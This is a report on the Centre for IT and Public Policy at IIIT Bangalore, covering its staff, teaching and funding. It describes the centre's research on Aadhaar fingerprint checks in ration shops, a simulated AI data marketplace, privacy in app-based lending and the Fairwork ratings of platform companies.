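# The Centre for IT and Public Policy at IIIT Bangalore: research on digital public infrastructure, data and AI policy

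## The centre, its staff and its teaching

The Centre for Information Technology and Public Policy (CITAPP) is a small social science research centre at the International Institute of Information Technology Bangalore (IIIT Bangalore), an engineering institute in southern India. Its researchers study what happens when people have to go through a digital system to get something they need, such as a food ration, a loan or a day's work. Most of the studies concern India. Of the 26 projects in CITAPP's *Research Projects*, three have AI, algorithms or automation in the title, and the rest deal with matters such as identity numbers, radio spectrum, public WiFi and work through apps.

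Balaji Parthasarathy, who had taught at the institute since 2000, co-founded the centre in 2014, according to CITAPP's *Faculty Members & Advisors*. His colleague Amit Prakash also helped to set it up and became its convenor, or head, in June of that year. The centre's project list includes Parthasarathy's study of how multinational companies form research alliances to reach poor customers, which dates from 2012, and a history of engineers in colonial and post-colonial India, which began in January 2014. The list therefore seems to include work that staff began before the centre existed.

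On its *About Us* page, CITAPP calls itself an "interdisciplinary research and advocacy centre" and gives four objectives. It wants to supply governments with rigorous research before they choose a policy, make technology useful to less privileged groups, help officials see how one policy affects another, and bring together technical tools such as digital maps, simulations and databases. The last objective fits one or two of the staff much better than the others, who mostly interview people. The word "advocacy" matters because researchers who set out to help the less privileged have a view about whom a system should serve. That view influences which questions they ask, but it is no reason to distrust their findings.

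### Aadhaar, UPI and digital public infrastructure

Much of the centre's work assumes some knowledge of India. Aadhaar is India's twelve-digit identity number, which the government links to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. Typically, a ration shopkeeper enters the number, the customer presses a finger on a reader, and the customer receives subsidised grain if a central database confirms the match. The check can fail because of a worn fingertip or a dead internet connection as easily as because of fraud, which is why several of the centre's researchers have spent so much time in ration shops.

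The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), launched in 2016, does for payments roughly what Aadhaar does for identity. It is a common set of rules and a shared switching system that moves money between any two participating bank accounts within seconds. The payer scans a shop's code or enters a short payment address, then types a PIN, and the two banks complete the transfer. Buyer and seller can use apps from rival companies because all the apps use the same system.

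Policymakers now call such systems digital public infrastructure (DPI), meaning shared digital systems, such as identity, payments and data exchange, on which governments and companies build their services. The term "digital public good" is narrower and covers openly licensed software, data or standards that any country or organisation may reuse. UPI is infrastructure but not a digital public good, because another country cannot simply download its code and run it. MOSIP, the identity software that engineers at IIIT Bangalore develop, is a digital public good, and it becomes infrastructure once a government runs a national identity system on it. Neither term requires state ownership; for example, a company owned by banks operates UPI.

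The closest thing the centre has to a home discipline is the study of information and communication technologies for development (ICTD). Researchers in this field ask whether computers, phones and databases make poor people better off, which poor people benefit, and what else has to be in place first. Prakash's early papers are typical. In 2007 he and Rahul De' published two papers on the computerisation of Indian land records, one of which includes the phrase "Importance of Development Context" in its title. Much of the centre's later work also examines the office, the village and the household as well as the technology.

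### Who works there, and who has left

The staff work on the same broad subject using different methods. Parthasarathy is an economic geographer with a doctorate from Berkeley. He first studied where and how software firms organise production, and has since moved towards app-based work. The Australia India Institute's *Prof Balaji Parthasarathy* names him as principal investigator of Fairwork India, which rates platform companies on how they treat workers. V. Sridhar works on the economics and regulation of telecommunications, especially radio spectrum, and on privacy policy. He also builds agent-based models, which are computer simulations of the overall result when many simple decision-makers interact. He has sat on government committees on telecoms and IT and has written more than 300 newspaper and magazine articles on telecom regulation.

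According to his IIIT Bangalore profile, Prakash trained as a civil engineer and spent over fifteen years working on government technology at Deloitte, PricewaterhouseCoopers and the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing before turning to research. He has therefore helped build the kind of system he now studies, mostly in nutrition, food rations, farming and education.

Preeti Mudliar is a communication scholar who studies technology through ethnography, meaning long observation and interviews in the places where people use it. According to IIIT Bangalore's profile of her, her subjects include the fingerprint machine in the ration shop, WhatsApp groups in a college that keeps men and women apart, and how gender affects who uses public WiFi. She has also published two short stories about digital futures.

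Much of the centre's research on identity and automation is the work of people who have since left, including Janaki Srinivasan and Bidisha Chaudhuri. Srinivasan has degrees in physics and information technology and a Berkeley doctorate in information management. She studies how gender, caste and class affect people's use of technology, and her later work is on privacy and digital lending. She left in October 2024 and is now at the Oxford Internet Institute. Chaudhuri, a sociologist by training, worked on digital identity, automation and the ethics of AI, and is now at the University of Amsterdam. Between them, they are the first-named leads on ten of the 26 listed projects, and Chaudhuri led two of the three with AI, algorithms or automation in the title.

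It is unclear who runs the centre now. Prakash was convenor from June 2014 to October 2020, and Srinivasan held the post later. In May 2026, CITAPP's staff list still showed her as convenor, with the note "Till October 2024", and listed no successor. Prakash's profile lists his CITAPP term as finished and shows him as convenor of the institute's accessibility centre. The post may be vacant, or the website may not have been updated with the current convenor's name.

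Mudliar's position is uncertain for a similar reason. CITAPP listed her as a current member in May 2026, and the institute listed her as a member of its Senate for 2024–25. But IIIT Bangalore's *Faculty Members*, which covers the department of the centre's other professors, did not list her among either current or past faculty in July 2026. The faculty profiles that the department posted between October and December 2025 (IIIT Bangalore, 2025) do not include her either. The department's list is probably the better guide to 2026, because CITAPP's still describes a book by Sridhar as due in 2022, although Routledge published it in November 2021. Even so, Mudliar may be missing from the department's list only because she does not belong to the department.

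The centre still appeared to be active in mid-2025. CITAPP advertised a two-day workshop on digital public infrastructure in July 2025, which the institute hosted with the University of Amsterdam, and its seminar series lists a talk on caste and mobile phones in August 2025. But the series lists no talks for 2024–25, the academic year in which Srinivasan left.

### The department around it

The Department of Digital Humanities and Societal Systems is newer than the centre, and outsiders can easily confuse the two. IIIT Bangalore's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024) records that the institute appointed its first heads of department that year, including Prakash as head of this one. The department hires and teaches. IIIT Bangalore's *About Us* describes CITAPP as one of several centres the department works with, alongside others for accessibility, electronic health, and ethical AI and connected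 devices.

The department had six faculty members in July 2026. Three of them, Parthasarathy, Prakash and Sridhar, are also CITAPP staff. The other three are more recent arrivals whom CITAPP does not list as its own, though their interests are close to the centre's:

- Sanju Ahuja studies "dark patterns", web designs that push people into spending more time or money or giving away more data, and IIIT Bangalore describes her aim as measuring them in a form that regulators can use.
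- Chinar Mehta, a former software engineer, writes on technology, caste and gender, including the digital tracking of sanitation workers, and IIIT Bangalore also lists a four-country project on teenagers and generative AI.
- Shubha Krishnamurthy spent two decades in software development before a doctorate on remote health care, in which, according to IIIT Bangalore, she examined how information systems for care at a distance affect patients' health.

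A similar caution applies to the institute's other units. IIIT Bangalore lists MOSIP, the Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure and the Centre for Open Societal Systems separately from CITAPP, and their achievements are not the centre's, although some people work across units. S. Rajagopalan, whom CITAPP lists as visiting faculty, is also the honorary project head of MOSIP. The institute's governing body extended his MOSIP engagement by five years in March 2025, according to IIIT Bangalore's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025).

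### Teaching

The centre's staff have done most of the institute's teaching on technology and society. Their main programme was the MSc in Digital Society, a two-year, full-time degree open to graduates of any discipline. According to IIIT Bangalore's *M.Sc. (Digital Society)*, the institute has offered it since 2015. The degree combined computer science, research methods, economics and other social sciences. Students could lean towards design, data, or research and policy, and spent the last of four semesters on a thesis or an internship. The programme was always small, with 14 of the institute's 343 graduates in 2024 and 12 of its 372 in 2025.

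The MSc most likely took its last students in 2023 and has since been replaced by a diploma, though the institute has not announced whether the degree continues. The latest intake listed in IIIT Bangalore's *M.Sc. (Digital Society) Admissions* is for 2023–25, with applications closed, and the twelve graduates of 2025 were presumably from that intake. In July 2024 the institute started a one-year Post Graduate Diploma in Digital Product Design and Management, which 33 students received in June 2025. IIIT Bangalore's *Programme after bachelors degree* still listed both programmes in April 2026, but by July the department's home page showed only the diploma.

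If so, the programme's purpose has changed as well as its length. The MSc aimed to produce people who would, among other things, engage in policymaking and advocacy, while the diploma is for future product managers, designers and user researchers. IIIT Bangalore's *Post Graduate Diploma in Digital Product Design and Management* lists core courses for 2025–26 that include data analysis, qualitative user research, product finance and software architecture. Regulation appears only as one of four tentative electives. The fee is 384,000 rupees for the year. Diploma students who do well can go straight on to a master's degree by research in the Digital Society field and carry over their course credits.

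That research master's and a PhD are the degrees closest to the centre's own work. CITAPP's *Academics* divides the field into how and where firms produce digital technology, how governments and markets use it to meet social needs, and the tools for studying both. Students' research can be practical. Deepa Austin, whose doctorate features in CITAPP's *Celebrating 2024's Graduates* (2024), for example, worked under Prakash on designing health information systems for managing child malnutrition.

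Engineering students take individual courses with the centre's staff, and some write a thesis with them. Prakash teaches a course on technology ethics and AI that draws on philosophy, anthropology, sociology and political science, and students apply what they learn to the design of actual systems. Another course, on e-governance applications, is for fourth-year engineers. One student on the integrated master's programme recalled taking only technical courses before Chaudhuri's digital sociology class, but CITAPP chose that testimonial for its own home page, so it may not reflect how the average engineer reacted. Chaudhuri also taught outside the institute, through a four-week open online course called *Towards an Ethical Digital Society*, which ran in January and February 2022 for anyone with a bachelor's degree.

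### Who pays for the research

The centre's known funding comes project by project from many sources, with technology companies prominent among them. Google paid for Mudliar's 2017–18 evaluation of its public WiFi service, Facebook has funded Sridhar, and the Mobile World Capital Foundation in Barcelona supported a study of beauticians who find work through apps. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, has paid for research on content moderators and on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, price, rate or discipline work. Another UN body, the Asian and Pacific Training Centre for ICT for Development, commissioned training material for officials. Indian funders include Azim Premji University and The Hindu Centre for Politics and Public Policy. According to CITAPP's *News*, the Center for Effective Global Action at Berkeley and the Australia India Institute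 in Melbourne also gave grants in 2023.

Adding these up would not give the centre's budget. Prakash's project list, for instance, runs from the computerisation of Maharashtra's public works department, which began in 1997, to a Microsoft-funded AI programme for 2025–27. Only one of its current entries is linked to CITAPP by name.

Most projects on the centre's own list lasted under three years, and several lasted one year or less. The two longest with full dates, Chaudhuri's on automation and on algorithmic fairness, ran for five years, from September 2018 to August 2023. Shorter grants will pay for a season of fieldwork or a single model, but seldom for returning to the same village five years later to see what changed.

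Some funders also had a stake in the subject of the research. Google funded an evaluation of one of its own products, and the MOSIP project, which makes identity software for governments, funded Prakash's 2020–22 research on digital identity in India's food ration system. Readers of these two studies should know who paid for them, but the funding does not show that either funder influenced the results. MOSIP also has good reason to want to know how identity systems fail.

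## Field studies of digital identity, welfare and automation

Most of the centre's fieldwork on digital identity has taken place in and around ration shops. India's Public Distribution System sells subsidised grain through these shops, and a 2013 law entitles about three-quarters of the rural population and half of the urban population to buy it. For years, much of the grain did not reach the people entitled to it. Dealers sold some of it on the open market, and some rations were claimed in the names of people who did not exist.

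Aadhaar's supporters expected an identity check to stop much of this. Chaudhuri quotes two of them in *India's digital identity push is reshaping how the state treats its citizens*. Prime Minister Narendra Modi wrote in 2016 that his government was "eliminating the role of middlemen". Nandan Nilekani, the first head of the authority that issues the numbers, argued that a linked identity system would make dealing with the state far less traumatic. According to the Deccan Herald, the authority also proposed letting people collect their grain from any ration shop in their state. Governments would then restock each shop based on how much its customers had verifiably collected.

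### One ration transaction

*Whither Humane-Computer Interaction?* (Mudliar, 2020) is the centre's most detailed account of the check in practice. Mudliar visited ten villages in Ajmer district, Rajasthan, between March 2017 and June 2019. She watched and interviewed 136 adults and 42 children at 14 ration shops, and also spoke to officials and five schoolteachers.

In principle, the dealer connects a small point-of-sale machine to the mobile internet, enters the household's ration card number and selects the customer's name from the list of family members. The customer gives a fingerprint, and a recorded voice announces whether the Aadhaar server found a match. If it did, the household can buy its wheat for the month at two rupees a kilogram.

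The network connection often failed before customers' fingerprints could be checked. Nine of the 14 shops had a poor signal, mostly because they were far from the highway and had no phone mast nearby. To get a signal, dealers switched between SIM cards from different networks, and children climbed trees and roofs to hold up an antenna. Some dealers took everyone's fingerprints first and handed out the wheat afterwards, so customers who had passed the check still had to wait.

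The fingerprint check was the next obstacle. Of the 136 adults whose checks Mudliar watched, 56 succeeded on the first attempt and 30 on the second or third. The other 50, more than a third, kept failing after the third attempt. Age and manual work wear fingerprints down, and in March people in Ajmer pull up thorny chickpea plants with their bare hands. One man in the queue entertained the others by imitating the machine's voice: "You have become old. Your Aadhaar is incorrect." The failure rate Mudliar saw was probably higher than the district's yearly average, because she did some of her fieldwork during the chickpea harvest, when, according to dealers, failures were most common.

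After a few failures, the dealer decides what happens next. He typically allows four to ten attempts with different fingers before sending the customer to wash or asking them to come back another day. People who know they have bad fingerprints scrub with salt and rub in oil before leaving home. When that does not work, they squat outside the shop and scour their fingers with soil in front of everyone. One woman told Mudliar she was grateful that her veil hid her face while she did it.

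Officially, a customer whose fingerprint failed had two alternatives. The main one was a one-time code sent to their phone, but Mudliar found no sign that anyone used it after a failure. The fingerprint check was introduced because of fears of fraud, and administrators also suspected dealers of using the codes to steal unclaimed grain. They had sent dealers notices demanding explanations, so most dealers refused to use codes at all. The other alternative was an exemption, which an official could grant after looking at the person's hands. Officials did not grant exemptions easily, and they re-examined people from time to time.

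The phone code has since become a normal part of the process. Mudliar (2026), in *Authenticating Welfare Efficiency*, a report she wrote as a fellow at the Australia India Institute, describes it as the next step after three failed scans. The code spares people from scrubbing with soil, but the household now has to keep a working phone number. If there is only one handset, the main earner has usually taken it to work. She also reports that if someone's name or date of birth differs between databases, the family may have to go from office to office correcting it, and cannot collect its grain until the records agree.

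### Children at the machine

Many families in Ajmer dealt with failed fingerprints by sending a child, whose fingerprints the machine usually accepted. The youngest child Mudliar saw was six. A 68-year-old man had put his grandson on his ration card for this purpose, and a construction worker planned his eight-year-old daughter's trips to her mother's village around the arrival of the wheat. The officials Mudliar interviewed knew about this and treated it as a solution. All of them told her that families with children should not worry about failed fingerprints.

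A primary school teacher said that at least four or five of her pupils missed at least a day of school each month for the check. Mudliar filed three freedom of information requests in 2019 to find out how common this was, but had received no answer when her paper went to press. She eventually got records for rural Rajasthan. In her 2026 report, she writes that children from households below the poverty line accounted for a disproportionate share of the checks.

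She concludes that these children lose several days of school a month. The evidence for missed school comes from the interviews, which are convincing but few. The records show who pressed the sensor but not what that child would otherwise have been doing, so they cannot establish her conclusion alone. Poorer households may also have more children.

This workaround may also be becoming less available. IDR's *Infrastructures of exclusion* describes a newer exercise in which every person on a ration card has to pass a fingerprint or iris check. A grandfather with worn fingerprints cannot send his grandson in his place, though the iris scan may help.

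### Distance, middlemen and women

In *Distant, opaque and seamful*, Chaudhuri (2021) examines how the same system changes people's idea of the state, drawing on ethnographic fieldwork on welfare payments and rations in Jharkhand, in eastern India. She argues that people who deal with the state through Aadhaar find it distant, opaque and "seamful", the opposite of seamless: they notice where one database meets another because they have to sort out the mismatch. In her shorter article, she explains that control over welfare has moved from the village to the district office, and that even local officials cannot see how the system reaches its decisions.

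Chaudhuri argues that Aadhaar has made middlemen more necessary, the reverse of what Modi promised. One of her examples is a man in Rajasthan who went to an internet kiosk to change the phone number on his Aadhaar record. He paid the operator 50 rupees, did not understand what the operator did, and left a photocopy of his card behind. Debates about Aadhaar and privacy tend to focus on state surveillance, and Chaudhuri thinks they overlook photocopies like this one.

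Chaudhuri and Prakash led the project *National Digital IDs, Efficiency and/or Inclusion* from August 2018 to March 2022, with MOSIP funding. CITAPP lists two publications for the project, the Jharkhand paper and a 2021 paper by Nikita Nagaraj and Prakash on what its title calls "neglect of the 'local'" in Aadhaar-based rations. Chaudhuri also co-wrote a 2020 paper on exclusion from rations in Andhra Pradesh and Karnataka.

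Two other Aadhaar projects are much less well documented. Srinivasan led Digital Identities in 2016–17. IIIT Bangalore says the project aimed to examine identity from the perspective of individuals and households, but gives no field sites or results. According to WebJosh's *Onus of ensuring inclusion of all citizens in welfare schemes on governments*, Srinivasan said at a conference on digital identity that her research had found that some people held several identity documents as a way of coping, for example women who had moved away from home to marry. Officials often assume that people with several documents are cheating. Her remark may be based on this project.

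Women, Aadhaar and Exclusion, which Chaudhuri worked on from March 2019 to March 2021, asked whether a system that treats men and women alike can still create or reinforce barriers for women. IIIT Bangalore gives no results for this study either, but Mudliar's interviews suggest that such a system can. One widow in Ajmer lived with two small children and a mother-in-law whose fingerprints did not work. Her own often failed too, and the shop was a four-kilometre walk away, so she waited there with the children until everyone else had finished and then tried again. The rules of the fingerprint check do not mention women, but they are hard to meet unless somebody in the household has a free day.

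### How often the check fails

This fieldwork cannot measure how many people go without food because of Aadhaar. That requires a large survey, such as the one of 136,120 people that Mudliar cites. Authentication failures affected 4.7 per cent of those surveyed: 3.2 per cent got their rations by some other means and 1.5 per cent got none.

That figure and the one from Ajmer, where more than a third of people were still failing after three attempts, measure different things, so both could be right even though the first looks much better. Someone who gets through on the ninth attempt, after four hours, presumably counts as a success in the survey, as would the mason who told Mudliar that collecting his wheat had sometimes cost him two days' wages. Fieldwork is good at finding such delays and lost wages because the researcher is there when they happen.

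Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022), in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs*, cite an estimate that 330 million people regularly use Aadhaar for rations. If 1.5 per cent of them got nothing, that would be about five million people. This rough calculation leaves out anyone who never managed to link an Aadhaar number to a ration card.

The best evidence for the supporters' case comes from a review by Muralidharan and his colleagues, economists who have evaluated some of these reforms themselves. They conclude that biometric checks have reduced leakage in several settings, but that the effect on recipients depends on how officials run the checks. In one study they cite, black-market diversion of subsidised cooking gas fell by 15 to 19 per cent after the government began paying the subsidy directly to verified customers.

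They also explain that fingerprint checks can detect claims for customers who do not exist or who have already collected the month's grain. The checks cannot stop a dealer from recording 20 kilograms and handing over 18, or help a poor family that officials left off the list.

The centre's studies are weakest on savings. A researcher in a ration shop can see the people the machine turns away, but not the fictitious customers removed from the register. Mudliar and Chaudhuri's evidence therefore does not show that the check achieves nothing. The government's savings figures, in turn, give no information about the soil.

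Both kinds of research suggest that much of the harm comes from the lack of a second way to prove who you are, which would be much easier to fix than unreadable fingerprints. Muralidharan and colleagues report that officials in a public works programme in Andhra Pradesh could take a fingerprint on paper or have a trusted local official vouch for the worker, and this appears to have reduced exclusion significantly. In Ajmer, where people had no such option in practice, a failed fingerprint meant more waiting or no wheat.

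The check may also not need to happen every month. Allu, Deo and Devalkar (2019), in *Alternatives to Aadhaar based Biometrics in the Public Distribution System*, argue that most of the benefit comes from using biometrics once, at registration, though they add that nobody has measured this rigorously. Muralidharan and colleagues agree that if the problem is invented customers, linking each account to Aadhaar once may be enough. But if people can collect their grain from any shop, the government has to know each time who has already collected what.

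So people have to give a fingerprint every month partly because the system lets them choose between shops, as the Aadhaar authority promised. That may well be worthwhile for someone who moves between cities for work, but it is harder to see how it helps the widow in Ajmer, who already walks four kilometres to the shop she has.

### Public records and algorithms

Prakash and Srinivasan have also studied the records that welfare programmes produce. In 2020, they and Rajesh Hanbal published a paper on the politics of how officials produce open government data, which are official records that a government publishes for anyone to use. "Seeing data like a state" (2023), by the same three researchers, is about such data in an Indian livelihoods programme.

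Their title alludes to James Scott's book *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which argued that governments simplify a society in order to count and administer it, and lose much local knowledge in the process. Applied to open data, this argument suggests that publishing a table does not by itself give citizens much power over the state, because officials have already decided what to record. For example, as Muralidharan and colleagues point out, a record of the grain sent to a ration shop does not show how much of it the dealer diverted. Customers could not trace the missing grain even if the government published every such record and all of them were accurate.

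It is hard to establish what came out of the two 2018–23 projects on automation, "Data and Algorithmic Fairness in Public Policies and Services" and "Humanising Automation". The Government of Karnataka funded at least one of them, apparently the fairness project. CITAPP says Chaudhuri led that project with Srinivasan and Sachit Rao, but lists no publications from it.

Some of the papers listed on Bidisha Chaudhuri's University of Amsterdam page fit the dates and subjects of this research. "Programmed welfare" (2022) is an ethnographic account of algorithmic practices in the ration system. Two later papers, written with Srravya Chandhiramowuli, are about data labelling, the work of tagging the images or text from which AI systems learn. The second, from 2024, is about the "human in the loop", a person who checks or corrects what an automated system does.

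The ration dealer is a human in the loop who often knows who the customer is but cannot overrule the machine. A 35-year-old labourer in Ajmer, whose fingerprints kept failing no matter how much he scrubbed his fingers, complained to Mudliar that "nobody is able to tell the machine about me or my needs".

Newer systems can also fail when a person's body has changed since enrolment, as with the worn fingertips. In November 2025 a reporter whose story appears on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site met a heavily pregnant woman in Bihar who had gone four months without food rations. An AI system could not match her face to her Aadhaar photograph, which was taken before her marriage.

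### From Aadhaar to digital public infrastructure

By 2025 Chaudhuri had widened her subject from Aadhaar to digital public infrastructure in general. The centre held a workshop on the same subject with the University of Amsterdam that July. A one-year seed grant from the university paid for the workshop, as part of a project called "Software states and citizen welfare" on the spread of such infrastructure through an alliance between Asia and Africa.

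CITAPP's *Unpacking the sociotechnical imaginaries of Digital Public Infrastructures (DPI)*, the call for participants, points out that Aadhaar and UPI were already famous when people began calling them digital public infrastructure. It proposed three themes:

- how technology and decoloniality, the attempt to throw off ways of thinking and dependencies left by colonial rule, shape each other
- the global politics behind technology built for public purposes
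- what happens when public services put the technology into practice

The theme of practice follows most directly from the ration studies. The other two themes need different evidence, since researchers can learn little about India's diplomatic aims from fieldwork in Rajasthan.

According to IIIT Bangalore, participants discussed how open these systems are, what consent could mean when organisations share people's data, who is responsible for mistakes, and how governments and private companies are linked. The call had asked for "critical" perspectives from the social sciences and humanities, so the workshop was well suited to planning research but not to testing the supporters' case.

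Chaudhuri had heard that case a month earlier, on a panel at the Internet Governance Forum. According to Digital Watch's *WS #98 Universal Principles Local Realities Multistakeholder Pathways for DPI* (2025), Sheo Bhadra Singh, an adviser to India's telecoms regulator, pointed to 1.33 billion people with a digital identity and 550 million bank accounts that require no minimum balance. Chaudhuri replied that Indians mostly think of UPI as Google Pay, and asked how a state could escape the influence of big technology companies already so embedded in its infrastructure.

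Another panellist, Keith Breckenridge of the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, called for governments to publish "metrics of exclusion" showing how many people's identity numbers are disabled at any moment and how long officials take to answer queries about them. Such figures would fill the largest gap in the centre's ration studies. The Rajasthan government made no official failure rate available for its fingerprint checks when Mudliar was working in Ajmer.

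## Models, surveys and ratings on AI data, digital credit and platform work

Some of the centre's staff have used simulation, surveys and ratings to deal with missing figures. Sridhar and three co-authors simulated a market for AI training data that India had proposed but not built. He and Srinivasan worked on a survey of 2,178 people who use financial apps. From 2019 to 2024, Parthasarathy's team scored companies such as Uber and Swiggy out of ten each year on how they treat the people who work through their apps.

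### A simulated market for AI data

In 2018 NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, proposed a marketplace where developers could buy data for training AI systems. The plan also included a market for data labelling. Companies were buying data informally, so it was hard to know what a fair price was. According to Analytics India Magazine, the government hoped a formal market would help new firms raise money, because investors could check how much a start-up needed to spend on data. WEF's *Towards data economy enabling framework* lists easy access to good data and a more level playing field among its aims.

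A Facebook-funded project on this proposal produced a simulation of such a market. *Market Dynamics and Regulation of a Crowd-Sourced AI Marketplace* (Dhamange, Soni and colleagues, 2022) describes this agent-based model. The programmer writes rules for simulated buyers and sellers, called agents, and the market's behaviour follows from thousands of their small decisions. The agents in this model differ from one another and learn as they go.

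The model has many sellers and only a few buyers, which economists call an oligopsony. That seems reasonable for AI data, since almost anyone with a phone can take and label photographs, but few companies can afford to train a large AI system. Sellers are in a weak position because a seller turned away by two buyers may have no other buyer to try.

Suppose a small firm in such a market sells photographs of diseased tomato leaves, each labelled with the disease. The firm chooses how carefully to check its labels and what to charge. A buyer picks its photographs over a rival's, trains a system on them, finds that one label in ten is wrong and leaves a poor rating. The firm's reputation falls, and in the next round buyers offer less or go elsewhere. The risk of a poor rating therefore gives the firm a reason to check its labels. Without ratings, buyers could not tell good data from bad until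 they had paid for it, and careful sellers would struggle to charge more than careless ones.

In the simulations, ratings were important in improving data quality and, as a result, sellers' reputations. Dhamange and colleagues then added regulators and compared types of rule. Very strict rules reduced the production of good datasets. Oversight combined with ratings made the market work better, and they recommend this combination to governments. Strict rules most likely did harm by raising costs. If the tomato-leaf firm had to pay for an outside audit before every sale, it might stop selling even if its labels were good.

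The finding against very strict rules suits a company like Facebook, which needs a great deal of data to build AI, although the modellers do recommend some regulation. A more serious weakness is that the market they modelled did not exist, so they had to decide how much agents care about quality and what it costs them to obey a rule. The results depend on those decisions. The simulation can show that strict rules could drive out good data, but not whether a particular Indian law would do so or how strict is too strict.

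A real marketplace might also have trouble getting honest ratings. If there are few buyers, each dataset will get few ratings, and a company that has found an excellent supplier has little reason to tell its competitors.

Later modellers have tried to make their agents more realistic. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), which presents one such model, argues that data markets are structurally opaque, so regulators cannot simply wait for better observations. It has large language models make choices in place of people, uses the answers to set how its agents behave, and then checks that the simulation reproduces known patterns in the data economy. Other researchers have compared simulated trades with records from real data marketplaces, for example by counting how many purchases each dataset attracts. Checks like these would make the 2022 result more convincing, though a language model's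 answer about what a data seller would do is also a guess.

The proposed marketplace does not seem to have opened. In March 2025 the government launched AIKosh, an online repository of datasets and AI models. A repository can work without prices or competing sellers, so the simulation's results may not apply to it.

### Borrowing with other people's data

App-based lenders often ask for no collateral. They use other evidence, such as online purchases, text messages, photo galleries and social networks, to judge whether someone will repay. Much of this evidence also concerns other people. A borrower's contact list includes her sister's and employer's numbers, and her photographs show her friends. Multi-party privacy is privacy in data that concerns or belongs to several people, which researchers call "co-owned" data.

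*Digital Consumer Credit in India*, an older article from the financial inclusion research group CGAP, describes loan apps that required borrowers to hand over their contact lists, call histories and photographs to install the app. Lenders used this material to pressure borrowers who paid late, a practice known as "debt-shaming". The contact lists included people who, unlike the borrower, had not even tapped a button to agree.

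Srinivasan, Sridhar and their colleague T. K. Srikanth studied how borrowers think about this, together with the Consumer Unity & Trust Society (CUTS), a consumer group based in Jaipur. The Center for Effective Global Action at Berkeley paid for the work. CITAPP's *My data or yours?* gives the plan in four parts:

- an observation of users under controlled conditions
- a large survey, backed by in-depth interviews
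- focus group discussions
- a second round of observation, this time in context

The plan was sensible because people's behaviour often doesn't match what they say about privacy, and a survey alone would record only what they say. CUTS's *My data or yours?* adds that the researchers wanted to compare people of different regions, genders, incomes and levels of education.

The study, which ran from March 2023 to August 2024, surveyed 2,178 people from Gujarat, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Uttar Pradesh. According to The Hindu's *Digital credit users aware of privacy concerns*, most knew about the privacy risks, but 55 per cent of respondents were neutral about what they would do to prevent intrusions. Sridhar told the newspaper that borrowers were "willing to trade off a lot of permissions" as long as they got the loan.

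The newspaper went further in its headline, saying that users "don't do much" to protect themselves. That may be true, but a neutral answer is weak evidence for it. Someone might choose the middle option because they don't mind, don't know what they could do, or think nothing would help. The other findings make the last two explanations plausible. Users thought an app should ideally get consent from everyone whose data it takes, but said the apps gave them no way to ask. A borrower who wanted her sister's permission to share her number would have to call her, and would probably still have to share the whole contact list.

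Most of the people surveyed were reasonably well off, which the researchers cited as evidence against the common belief that only poor people borrow from apps. The survey does show that better-off people use these apps, but not what share of all borrowers they make up, because their share of the sample depends on how the team found respondents. The sample also limits how widely the 55 per cent figure applies, since someone with a salary and access to a bank loan can refuse an app's demands, while someone who needs money for a hospital bill tonight may not be able to.

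Poorer borrowers also have the most to lose from stricter privacy rules. UCLA Anderson Review summarises a working paper by Sumit Agarwal and six co-authors, who studied what happened when privacy protection in India tightened. Consumers welcomed the change, but a large online lender had less data and approved significantly fewer loans. It was most likely to turn away younger, poorer and first-time borrowers, and people from historically marginalised communities. The centre's team likewise found that co-owned data helps expand access to credit. So a ban on using contact lists, for instance, would protect the borrower's sister but might lead the lender to refuse the loan.

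The team presented its findings at a workshop in August 2024. KNN India's *IIIT-Bangalore and CUTS International Highlights Privacy Challenges in India’s Digital Lending Sector* (2024) reports that Rakesh Maheshwari, a former senior official at India's IT ministry, countered that the central bank's lending guidelines and the 2023 data protection law already dealt with most of the privacy concerns. Jatinder Handoo, head of the lenders' association, favoured self-regulation under a scheme started by the central bank. Neither argument fully addresses the multi-party problem, because a rule that relies on the borrower's consent does not protect the people in her phone contacts. The survey did not measure how much those people mind, since it asked borrowers about their own loans. A good next step would be to survey people whom debt collectors have called about somebody else's loan.

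### How Fairwork scores a company

Platform work is paid work assigned through an app, such as delivery, driving or beauty services. The Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center coordinate the Fairwork ratings, and the centre leads the work in India. By the sixth Indian report, Fairwork (2024), the project had rated companies in 38 countries. The German development agency GIZ paid for that report, and no platform company contributed money.

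Fairwork judges companies on five principles. Pay has to be at least the local minimum wage after workers' costs, such as fuel. Conditions have to protect workers from the dangers of the job, and contracts have to be clear and free of unfair terms. Management has to treat workers fairly and give them a person to appeal to. For representation, companies have to let workers organise and be willing to negotiate with them.

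Each principle carries two points, and a company can earn the second only if it has earned the first. For pay, the first point is for the minimum wage and the second for a living wage, enough for a basic but decent standard of living. Zepto, a grocery delivery company, introduced regular outside audits of its algorithms, which count towards the second management point, but it got no credit for them because it had not earned the first.

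The team starts with contracts and other public documents, invites the company to send evidence, and interviews workers. Between March and July 2024 it interviewed 440 people in Bengaluru, Chennai, Delhi, Kochi and Thiruvananthapuram, 40 for each of 11 companies. The researchers found workers through acquaintances or by ordering something and asking the person who came. They avoided recruiting through the companies so that workers would not get into trouble for talking. Fairwork staff from other countries then scored the evidence separately, and companies could send more before the scores were final.

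The 2024 scores show how many points each company earned out of two for each principle:

| Company | Service | Pay | Conditions | Contracts | Management | Representation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bigbasket | groceries | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Swiggy | food delivery | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Urban Company | home and beauty services | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Zomato | food delivery | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
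| BluSmart | taxis | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Zepto | groceries | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Amazon Flex | parcels | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Flipkart | parcels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ola | taxis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Porter | goods transport | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uber | taxis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

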